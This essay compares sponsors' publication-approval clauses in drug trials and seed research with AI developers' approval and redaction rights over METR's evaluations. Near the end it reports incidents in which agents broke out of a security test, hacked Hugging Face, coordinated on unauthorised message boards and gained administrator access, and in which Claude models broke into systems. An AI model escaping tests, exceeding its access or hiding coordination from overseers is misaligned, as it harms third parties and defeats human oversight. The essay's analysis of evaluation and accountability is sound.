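For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues read 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86%), the company could review the manuscript, and in some cases it could also forbid publication. Only 39 imposed no constraint, mostly in trials sponsored by investigators rather than a company. The other 24 referred to separate documents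 that Kasenda and colleagues could not see.

The 86% includes rights to review and rights to forbid publication, so both a 30-day right to comment and a veto count towards it. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count the two kinds of right separately, but much of the wording was too ambiguous. The Danish figure of 22 out of 44 has a similar flaw, since it combines approval of the manuscript with ownership of the data.

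The researchers then checked how the published papers described these agreements. Journals had published 240 of the trials in which the company had a right to review or forbid publication. The papers for 177 of these did not mention the agreement, 45 described it correctly, and 18 suggested that the company had no such right. Company employees also co-authored two thirds of all the papers in the study, so a sponsor could influence the text without invoking any clause.

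Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, give the best breakdown of sponsors' powers by type. They used freedom-of-information requests to get the protocols, and publication agreements where available, for 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012–13. The sponsor could review manuscripts in 30 trials and delay publication in 21. In 14 the researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments, while in 13 they had to comply, which gave the sponsor something close to a power to approve the manuscript. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, 29 had some constraint. None of the consent forms told patients about the constraints. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

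American universities reported stricter standards. In 2004 Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed the administrators who handle trial contracts at 107 of the 122 US medical schools they approached, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2005. According to Kasenda and colleagues' summary, about 85% would not approve a clause that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* emphasised how much the schools differed over some other restrictions.

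The American and European findings conflict less than they seem to. Mello and colleagues asked administrators which terms they would accept but did not read the contracts they had signed. A school can refuse a veto and still accept review and delay, which the European studies would count as a constraint. The studies also covered different countries and years. Even so, about one American school in seven did not rule out a sponsor's veto seven years after the Dong paper was finally published.

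### How many findings were lost

These studies show that sponsors often had power over publication and that readers seldom learned of it, but not how often sponsors used that power. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask researchers whether a company had withheld anything, and they say they cannot estimate how many papers the agreements changed, delayed or prevented.

Their counts allow a rough check on whether these clauses suppressed many results. Of the 393 trials in which the company could review or forbid publication, 61% led to a published paper, against 72% of the 39 without constraints. With only 39 trials in the second group, the gap could easily be chance. The remaining 215 protocols did not mention an agreement or referred to one that the team could not see, and 56% of those trials led to a paper, the lowest rate of the three. The groups also differ in size and sponsorship, so the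 comparison is weak evidence about the clauses' effect.

A survey that JAMA published alongside the Dong paper gives more direct evidence of motives. Rennie reports that almost 20% of the 2,100 life scientists surveyed had delayed results by more than six months. Of those 410 scientists, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey does not make clear whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delays, and delaying results is different from never publishing them.

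The known cases of sponsors blocking publication are a minimum, and nobody knows how far the true number exceeds them. The public heard about Dong because JAMA had already set the paper in type and a newspaper investigated. A researcher who gives up after the sponsor's first refusal leaves no such record, and one who expects a refusal may never write the paper.

The harm from a single delay is hard to measure too. Four months after the Dong paper appeared, Daily Bruin (1997) quoted a claim that sales of Synthroid had not changed. Four months may have been too short for sales to respond, or doctors and patients may have preferred a familiar brand regardless of the evidence. The $356 million a year was an estimate of what Americans could save, so we can't simply multiply it by the years of delay to get the cost of the consent clause.

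### What changed after the Dong case

Universities tightened their procedures. In late 1995, according to Public Citizen, UCSF issued guidelines urging researchers not to sign contracts that made publication depend on the sponsor's consent. Many institutions now send every trial contract through a central office. *Clinical Trials Contracting (CTO)*, from OHSU, a public university in Oregon, warns investigators that they will have no liability cover if a contract lacks the institution's required signature. This addresses the position Dong was in, but does so by leaving careless researchers without cover. OHSU also says that Oregon's public-records law prevents it from keeping an agreement's existence secret.

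The University of Texas System gives its negotiators advice that would have helped Dong more directly. It tells them to keep the university's own data and results out of the definition of confidential information, or else to make an exception for publication. It also tells them to make the duty of secrecy "subject to" the right to publish.

In September 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, issued rules to protect authors' control over sponsored research. Under a later version, authors should avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish "when and where they choose". Editors may decline a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish it.

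Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 institutions and concluded that the rules had "largely been ignored", according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* (2002). Duke Health reports that at the median institution, only 1% of agreements for multicentre trials guaranteed authors independent access to all the data. But the survey began in November 2001, two months after the rules appeared, so it mostly measured the contracts that the editors had set out to change.

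In 2004 the editors' committee also announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A sponsor can still veto publication of a registered trial, but the veto is easier to notice because anyone can see that the trial took place and ask where its results are. Registration was still incomplete in 2012–13. Paludan-Müller and colleagues searched the registries for 1,401 trials that Danish committees had approved and could not find 794 of them. The search may have missed some registered trials, because the committees' list gave little information to search with.

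Since 2013, a widely used checklist for trial protocols has included items for disclosing contracts that limit researchers' access to data and any restrictions on publication. The protocol for the *Reducing Exposures to Endocrine Disruptors (REED) study* reproduces both items. The checklist does not forbid such restrictions.

Approval clauses still exist, and some trial protocols now state them openly. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, the protocol for a trial in the nerve disease ALS, bars investigators from publishing any of the results without the sponsor's written consent. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (Deer, Nunley and colleagues, June 2026) describes a trial of an injection for back pain in which the manufacturer has a role in analysing the data, writing the report and deciding whether to submit it.

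A cornea-transplant protocol, *UV light-mediated corneal crosslinking as (lymph)angioregressive pretreatment to promote graft survival*, has more cautious terms. The sponsor must approve publications in advance but promises not to withhold them "for non-scientific reasons". This would stop a company that admitted it was protecting sales, but it would be less effective against one like Boots, which presented nearly all its objections as scientific. The promise would be more effective if someone other than the sponsor judged whether the reasons were scientific.

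### Which reasons for review a short delay satisfies

Patents are the easiest reason for delay to accommodate. Publishing an invention before filing an application can destroy the right to a patent, so a sponsor needs time to review the manuscript and file. NIH's 30 to 60 days and the University of California's extra 60 were meant for this. Once the sponsor has filed, it has no patent reason to delay the paper further. Kasenda and colleagues accept pending applications as grounds for delaying publication but never for withholding results altogether.

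Delay alone doesn't protect a trade secret, such as the recipe for a tablet's coating, because the information will still need protection when the delay ends. The sponsor needs time to find such details and a narrow right to have them removed, limited to information it supplied. Trial results are rarely information of that kind, so the Texas advice to keep them out of the definition of confidential information matters.

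Sponsors also want to correct mistakes, and they often know the product better than the researchers do. A right to comment is enough for that, and a sponsor that still thinks the study is wrong can publish a rebuttal. *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* adds that the two sides may need to discuss whether the law requires them to report an effect to a regulator. It accepts review before publication for such purposes if the contract states the permitted grounds and time limits in advance. Otherwise a sponsor can send repeated rounds of comments, as Boots did.

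Trials at many hospitals sometimes justify a longer wait before publication. The back-pain trial plans to enrol up to 446 patients at up to 21 sites, or about 21 at each, and results from so few people could easily be misleading. It makes sense for each hospital to hold back its own results until the main paper is out. But a contract that makes everyone wait until every site has finished is risky. Relias Media's *Six prime areas for potential problems* quotes a warning that a company could delay publication by keeping one site going, and suggests setting a fixed date after which any hospital may publish.

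Fear of lost sales is different, because a damaging result is just as damaging after 60 days. A company with this fear wants the right to approve publication, which none of the reasons above justifies. But even a short delay can help it if the timing is right. If Boots had only been able to delay Dong's paper by 60 days from its planned publication on 25 January 1995, the paper would have appeared on 26 March, in the same month that BASF bought the company.

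## Publication approval and redaction in AI access agreements

University of California policy forbade the publication-approval clause that stopped Betty Dong from publishing, and NIH calls such clauses unacceptable in agreements for research tools. METR accepted one from OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic has since given up some of its control over METR's reports, but it is less clear how much OpenAI has changed its terms. METR is the best source on these changes because it usually states what control a developer had over its text, and often what the developer removed. These terms are known from the parties' own descriptions and some press reports, not from contract text.

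### OpenAI's right of approval

METR's October 2025 report on gpt-oss opens with a "note on independence". METR had signed an NDA that "required us to share this post with OpenAI for review and approval", and its earlier report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar process. Both reports are therefore at the strictest end of the scale from notice to approval.

OpenAI used this power lightly. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to the GPT-5 report: some details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. METR uses an assurance checklist to ask a developer to confirm the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. Sato said none of the cuts affected those conclusions.

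METR reviewed the method of OpenAI's worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, in which OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be dangerous to find out whether a malicious user could do the same with the downloadable weights. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. The publication review then led to one material edit to METR's draft. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model's dangerous capabilities as "High", and it described OpenAI's response partly by mentioning differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

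That reason fits OpenAI's contract, which protects almost anything an evaluator learns about its research. But the edit removed evidence about METR's recommendation on criteria, the only one of its six highly urgent recommendations that METR did not count as fully implemented. METR kept its criticism, including that OpenAI mentioned "internal pre-registered thresholds" but would not share them.

METR adds that it changed no conclusions after either review. That is probably true, but an approval right makes such a statement less informative, because OpenAI had to approve the statement too. If OpenAI had insisted on a softer conclusion, METR could have refused and published nothing, but it could not have published the original conclusion along with a complaint about the demand. Readers would have seen either a reassuring note or no report, and many would not have known that a report was missing.

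METR continued to test OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR (2025) mentions in a November progress report. OpenAI still had the right to approve publication in June 2026, when METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Much of METR's work with Anthropic has instead involved reviewing reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. METR reads an unredacted version of each report and then publishes a review. Anthropic might want to redact its own report, METR's review, or both.

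The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted one and asked it to comment publicly on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had cut
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
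- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts small and, on balance, justified. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. METR thought only two cuts mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the final version that METR had received this information, though not what it was.

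Readers of Anthropic's report could see every redaction and had an outsider's opinion of whether it mattered, though the outsider depends on the company for access, so the opinion is not entirely disinterested. Readers of drug trial reports rarely get this much information. None of the 44 Danish trial reports from the 1990s mentioned the sponsor's powers.

Private review also lets a developer improve its report before the public sees it. An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version listed nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. The report is better as a result, but readers can't see what the company first considered good enough. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it addressed this by publishing two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and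 one of a revision from 3 March. METR recommends the first review, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

Anthropic has allowed outside reviewers to publish unfavourable assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other criticisms, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

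METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the section contained no redactions for METR to judge. However, the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, such as internal tests and the staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out. A developer can thus avoid redactions by leaving details out when it writes a report, in which case a promise to mark every redaction does not help readers.

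As late as 20 October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication of at least one outside review and redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes to the wording and method in response to the company's feedback. The three METR researchers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, and they expected later work to run under different terms.

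### What the developers promised and what they sought

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish in September. Dario Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

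The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would take information to rivals. One of the people said the two sides had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters adds that the talks changed quickly, so these accounts are weaker evidence of the terms the companies obtained than of the terms they sought.

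The companies do not seem to have banned whole organisations, because METR gained its new access at Anthropic in October and was on OpenAI's list of evaluators in November. A ban on individuals would only require METR to keep separate teams. Observation by employees could do more damage, because an engineer with doubts about a safety decision is likely to say less to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room.

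Anthropic had already described a more open arrangement for one kind of work. In September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms concern METR's access to information and don't settle what it can publish.

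The investigation was useful before METR published anything. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a batch that its earlier search had missed, and one of those transcripts contained the fourth incident.

METR published a statement of its approach to working with AI companies on 14 October. Its later reports cite this approach as the basis for its right to disclose whether a developer has redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. On 15 October, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that it could not make public anything useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive material "like compute or training information".

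Amodei's proposal allowed redactions in only four categories and did not allow findings to be cut merely because they were unfavourable. METR soon published a report that used the new approach.

### The assessment of November 2026

On 5 November, METR released its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

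METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Under the terms given at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's summary of the terms mentions no veto, whereas the review of 20 October had stated one explicitly. This moves Anthropic one step down the scale, from approval to redaction.

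The wording is still broad. It contains none of Amodei's four categories, and read literally, it would also cover METR's conclusions, because they rely on internal data. METR says that in practice it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Work on the assessment began two months before the October announcement, so the two sides may have already agreed on this wording by then, and later assessments may use narrower wording.

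METR says Anthropic used this right to redact "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and its other descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

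| METR's report | The developer's power | Level on the scale | What METR removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI reviews and approves the text | Approval | A comparison with an unpublished draft |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic can veto the review or redact any part | Approval | Nothing |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Redaction | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

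Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely, but removed a great deal from the November review, over which it had less power. This is probably because the reviewers had different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from one document, while the November team had eleven weeks of internal data and interviews. An evaluator who sees more can report more that the company might want to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how restrictive a contract is.

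METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and in that case the terms worked better for readers. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

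Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 figure as non-public information, but it let METR publish both the number and the criticism. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR thought they might already have, though it accepted that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### What a reader can still check

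Readers of the acceleration assessment cannot see most of the best evidence for its conclusion, but they can test parts of the assessment, most usefully its analysis of test scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

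METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can investigate both explanations by testing released models. Readers can also see that "twice as fast" is uncertain for reasons unrelated to redaction.

METR also has the right to disclose when a finding depends on redacted evidence, so readers can infer that an unflagged finding doesn't depend much on anything Anthropic removed. Readers could not infer this under OpenAI's approval clause, because OpenAI could have deleted the flag.

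Anthropic's response gives METR's conclusions some support. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the head of the company's British and Irish business says that Anthropic broadly agrees with them (White, 2026). The company has all the evidence and would presumably have objected to a serious mistake. But it is not neutral. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and investors may be pleased to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

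The share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is much harder to check. To estimate it, METR had to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as more computing power or staff. That requires the kind of information about computing and training that Anthropic gives as its example of commercially sensitive material. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that developers' most valued intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

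METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A second team might review the same material and estimate 50% instead of 80%. Outsiders can't check whether it would, because the disagreement would be over judgement rather than a calculation that METR could publish.

The same difficulty applies to another central conclusion, that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic's redactions affected this point. A single serious bottleneck would refute the conclusion, so readers would want to know where METR looked.

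NIH's guidelines list the withholding of data among unacceptable terms. The November assessment does not meet that standard. But NIH wrote its rule for research tools such as mouse strains, whose owners seldom have secrets as valuable as a leading AI company's training methods.

### How a review can outlast the test

Biomedical contracts commonly give a provider 30 to 60 days to review a manuscript. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator the final version of a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to launch it on 25 March. The evaluator submits a draft of its results on 15 March. If the developer uses all of a 30-day review period, the evaluator cannot publish until 14 April, after the launch. For the public to see the results before the launch, the review period would have to be shorter than 10 days.

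| Review period | The evaluator may publish on | Compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22 March | 3 days before |
| 30 days | 14 April | 20 days after |
| 60 days | 14 May | 50 days after |
| Approval with no deadline | Whenever the developer agrees | Unknown |

A 60-day review adds about 5% to the length of a three-year drug trial, but in this example it takes more than four times as long as the testing and writing together.

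Real schedules have been this tight. METR sent OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. A 30-day review starting on the day METR sent the report would have ended on 31 August, more than three weeks after the launch. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, and METR's account of its review appeared 79 days later. That gap is longer than either of the periods that NIH considers reasonable, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's approval took all of it.

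The developer loses little from such a delay, because it has the evaluator's findings from the start. OpenAI received METR's recommendations on gpt-oss before the launch and acted on some of them. It also described the process in its own documentation for the model, as it did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The delay hurts the public more, because customers, journalists and regulators may have only the developer's version of the findings until the review ends.

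A late report may also be out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off.

The one advantage of waiting is that evidence from ordinary use accumulates. When METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report in March 2026, the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR acknowledges that it would have been less confident in its conclusion otherwise. This is a reason for evaluators to update their reports after a launch, but it doesn't justify withholding the first report until then.

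Anthropic and METR have shown that even a difficult review can be quick. METR's work at the company ended on 29 October, and the heavily redacted assessment appeared seven days later. The two organizations may have discussed redactions during the work, which is easier when the evaluator works in the developer's office. If Anthropic had taken 30 days from the end of the work, the assessment would have appeared on 28 November, quite possibly after the share sale the company was planning for that month.

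A contract could prevent this by ending the review after a fixed number of days or at launch, whichever comes first. It would need an exception for content such as a working attack, which the developer may need more time to defend against. The evaluator could publish the rest of the report on time and note that it had withheld something.

### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic presents redaction as part of a bargain. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. On this view, an evaluator without confidentiality obligations would see only what the company was prepared to show everybody. METR's autumn reports partly support this argument. METR described its review with no redactions as lightweight, while its reports that drew on internal data disclosed information that Anthropic had not.

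Competition is a more complicated reason for redaction. According to White, the redacted material is highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. For most companies, this would only be a concern about losing business. But Anthropic has also called on the whole industry to slow down, so it can argue that helping its rivals move faster would make everyone less safe. That argument may well be sincere, but the company's commercial interest and its stated safety interest favour the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular cut.

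Security rules that require codenames, separate teams and secure storage make it less likely that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. The fear of such leaks does not justify giving the developer control over the report, because redacting a report doesn't affect what an evaluator remembers.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, makes the most direct case against leaving the evidence out. Cotra (2026) argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the study of whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring the danger and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing them because readers know which rules the accountant applied, but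 an evaluator of AI risk has no such rules and has to rely on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot criticise that judgement or develop it into a standard.

Apollo Research is more optimistic about borrowing from auditors. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. This would suit evaluators who must work with heavy redactions. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of sabotage attempts, and the evaluator reports that the claim is false. Readers learn something important even if every transcript stays secret. METR's November question, how much AI is speeding up research, can't be answered with a simple true or false. Apollo's approach also only works if developers make claims precise enough to test, and Cotra complains that they mostly do not.

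The business committee of the British House of Commons later asked Anthropic for the full report, without the November redactions, and the company refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

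Byrne's distinction would apply equally to other readers. To protect itself from competitors, Anthropic needs to keep the evidence only from them. A second evaluator under the same duty of secrecy could read the redacted material and say publicly whether it agreed with METR's interpretation. It would probably judge the evidence better than a committee of politicians, although a committee has the advantage that Anthropic did not choose it.

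## Limits on questions, access and time

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything it finds can report only on what the developer let it examine. The contract's scope clause usually sets these limits before the work begins. It can list the questions the evaluator may ask, the model versions and records it may use, and how long it has. Readers are less likely to notice a narrow scope than a redaction, because a redaction can leave a visible mark in the report, while a question the contract ruled out usually doesn't.

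### The research ban on seed bags

Contracts can also restrict research on products already on sale, as they did with genetically modified corn. In February 2009, 26 American specialists in corn insects told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that seed companies were blocking independent research. More than half of the corn that American farmers planted in 2008 was genetically modified to make its own insecticide. Anyone could buy the seed, but buyers had to sign an agreement, set out on a tag on every bag, that prohibited research.

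In their statement, reproduced in GMWatch's *Corporate monopoly of science*, the scientists wrote that on many critical questions "no truly independent research can be legally conducted". They withheld their names because they feared the companies would cut them off, according to a newspaper report that the Cornucopia Institute reposted as *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*. A matching statement to a second EPA panel had 24 signatories, which is probably why accounts of the dispute give both numbers.

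Scientists could ask a company for permission to study its seed, but Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010) explain in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* why this was a poor substitute for buying a bag. Each project required a separate, slow negotiation. Scientists did not know whether a company would let them finish a multi-year study, so many never started one, and they were wary of proposing such work in grant applications. They had to get further permission to follow up a surprising result. Comparing rival products required an agreement with every company, and any of them could withdraw its seed if the results began to look bad.

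In these scientists' experience, the limits most hindered studies of the amount of insecticide in different parts of the plant, effects on harmless insects and streams, and comparisons between competitors. Elson Shields, an entomologist at Cornell University, complained to the EPA that companies made "selective denials and permissions" based on how friendly a scientist seemed to the technology. Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* reports that companies sometimes allowed an experiment but later blocked its publication because the results were unflattering.

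These agreements with seed companies also kept many of the most experienced scientists off the panels of outside experts that the EPA relies on, which nobody seems to have intended. The EPA counted the agreements as ties to industry, even though the scientists had signed them only because they could not study the seed otherwise.

These are the complainants' own accounts. They thought their colleagues' existing studies were good, but they objected that the companies had largely chosen the research questions.

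### What the companies conceded

The American Seed Trade Association invited both sides to a meeting in Ames, Iowa, in June 2009, and in September the industry approved a set of principles. Scientists at public institutions would be free to compare yields, test how well the insecticide worked, and study pest resistance and environmental effects. The principles did not cover breeding from the seed, reverse engineering it, or developing ways to detect the patented traits.

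The companies refused to remove the ban from the bags. Instead, they proposed multiyear agreements with whole universities, which would override the tag and let individual scientists do most kinds of research without asking permission. A few such agreements already existed, but hardly anyone knew about them.

Sappington and colleagues were cautiously optimistic but saw two weaknesses. Antitrust law prevented the association from forcing its members to comply, so a single company that stayed out could prevent a full comparison of products. The principles were also vague. Two large companies said informally that the principles allowed scientists to raise colonies of resistant insects, which are used to study how pests overcome the insecticide, but two others thought the principles did not allow this.

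The compromise seems to have worked only in part. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010) reported that Monsanto and others had made concessions, but that researchers still found them reluctant to allow independent analysis. Welsh, Glenna and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts*, surveyed entomologists in two regional research groups and found that they still faced limits on their work. They concluded that some kinds of public knowledge about crops were probably suffering. The survey can't measure how many experiments were never run, but it shows that the limits persisted years after the industry adopted the principles.

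Approving whole categories of research in advance is still a good idea. If the categories are clear, the company cannot judge each question by the answer it might produce. Evaluators of unreleased AI models need this more than the entomologists did, because they cannot buy the model at all.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI that three of their researchers would investigate. The agreement is not public, but Wijk and colleagues describe its terms in unusual detail. They could address seven questions:

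- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned, and how this changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed shortly before in a post on how to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* covered that post. The agreement left out three of METR's other topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security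 breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records that the investigators read came from 7 July or later, though, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators found support for the second date in the records, but checking the first was out of scope.

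These dates exclude much of what happened. OpenAI says its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that a team inside OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The investigators could not pursue the obvious question of why that warning did not prevent the attack.

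The cut-off made even the answers to permitted questions less reliable. OpenAI copied the contents of the main message board on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they could not check because they had no records of what the agents did in that final week.

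The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test an explanation in the usual way, by changing one detail of the agents' situation and seeing whether they behaved differently.

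The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, on a visit originally planned to last two days. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could request more data and eventually spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, and it also limited the investigators to publishing thirty direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, so they had to paraphrase some of the others for the public. Paraphrasing adds the investigators' interpretation, which makes it harder for readers to judge what an agent intended. The investigators marked the passages where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

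### What the later visits changed

The two planned days became six, because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | No confident conclusions, because the investigators did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
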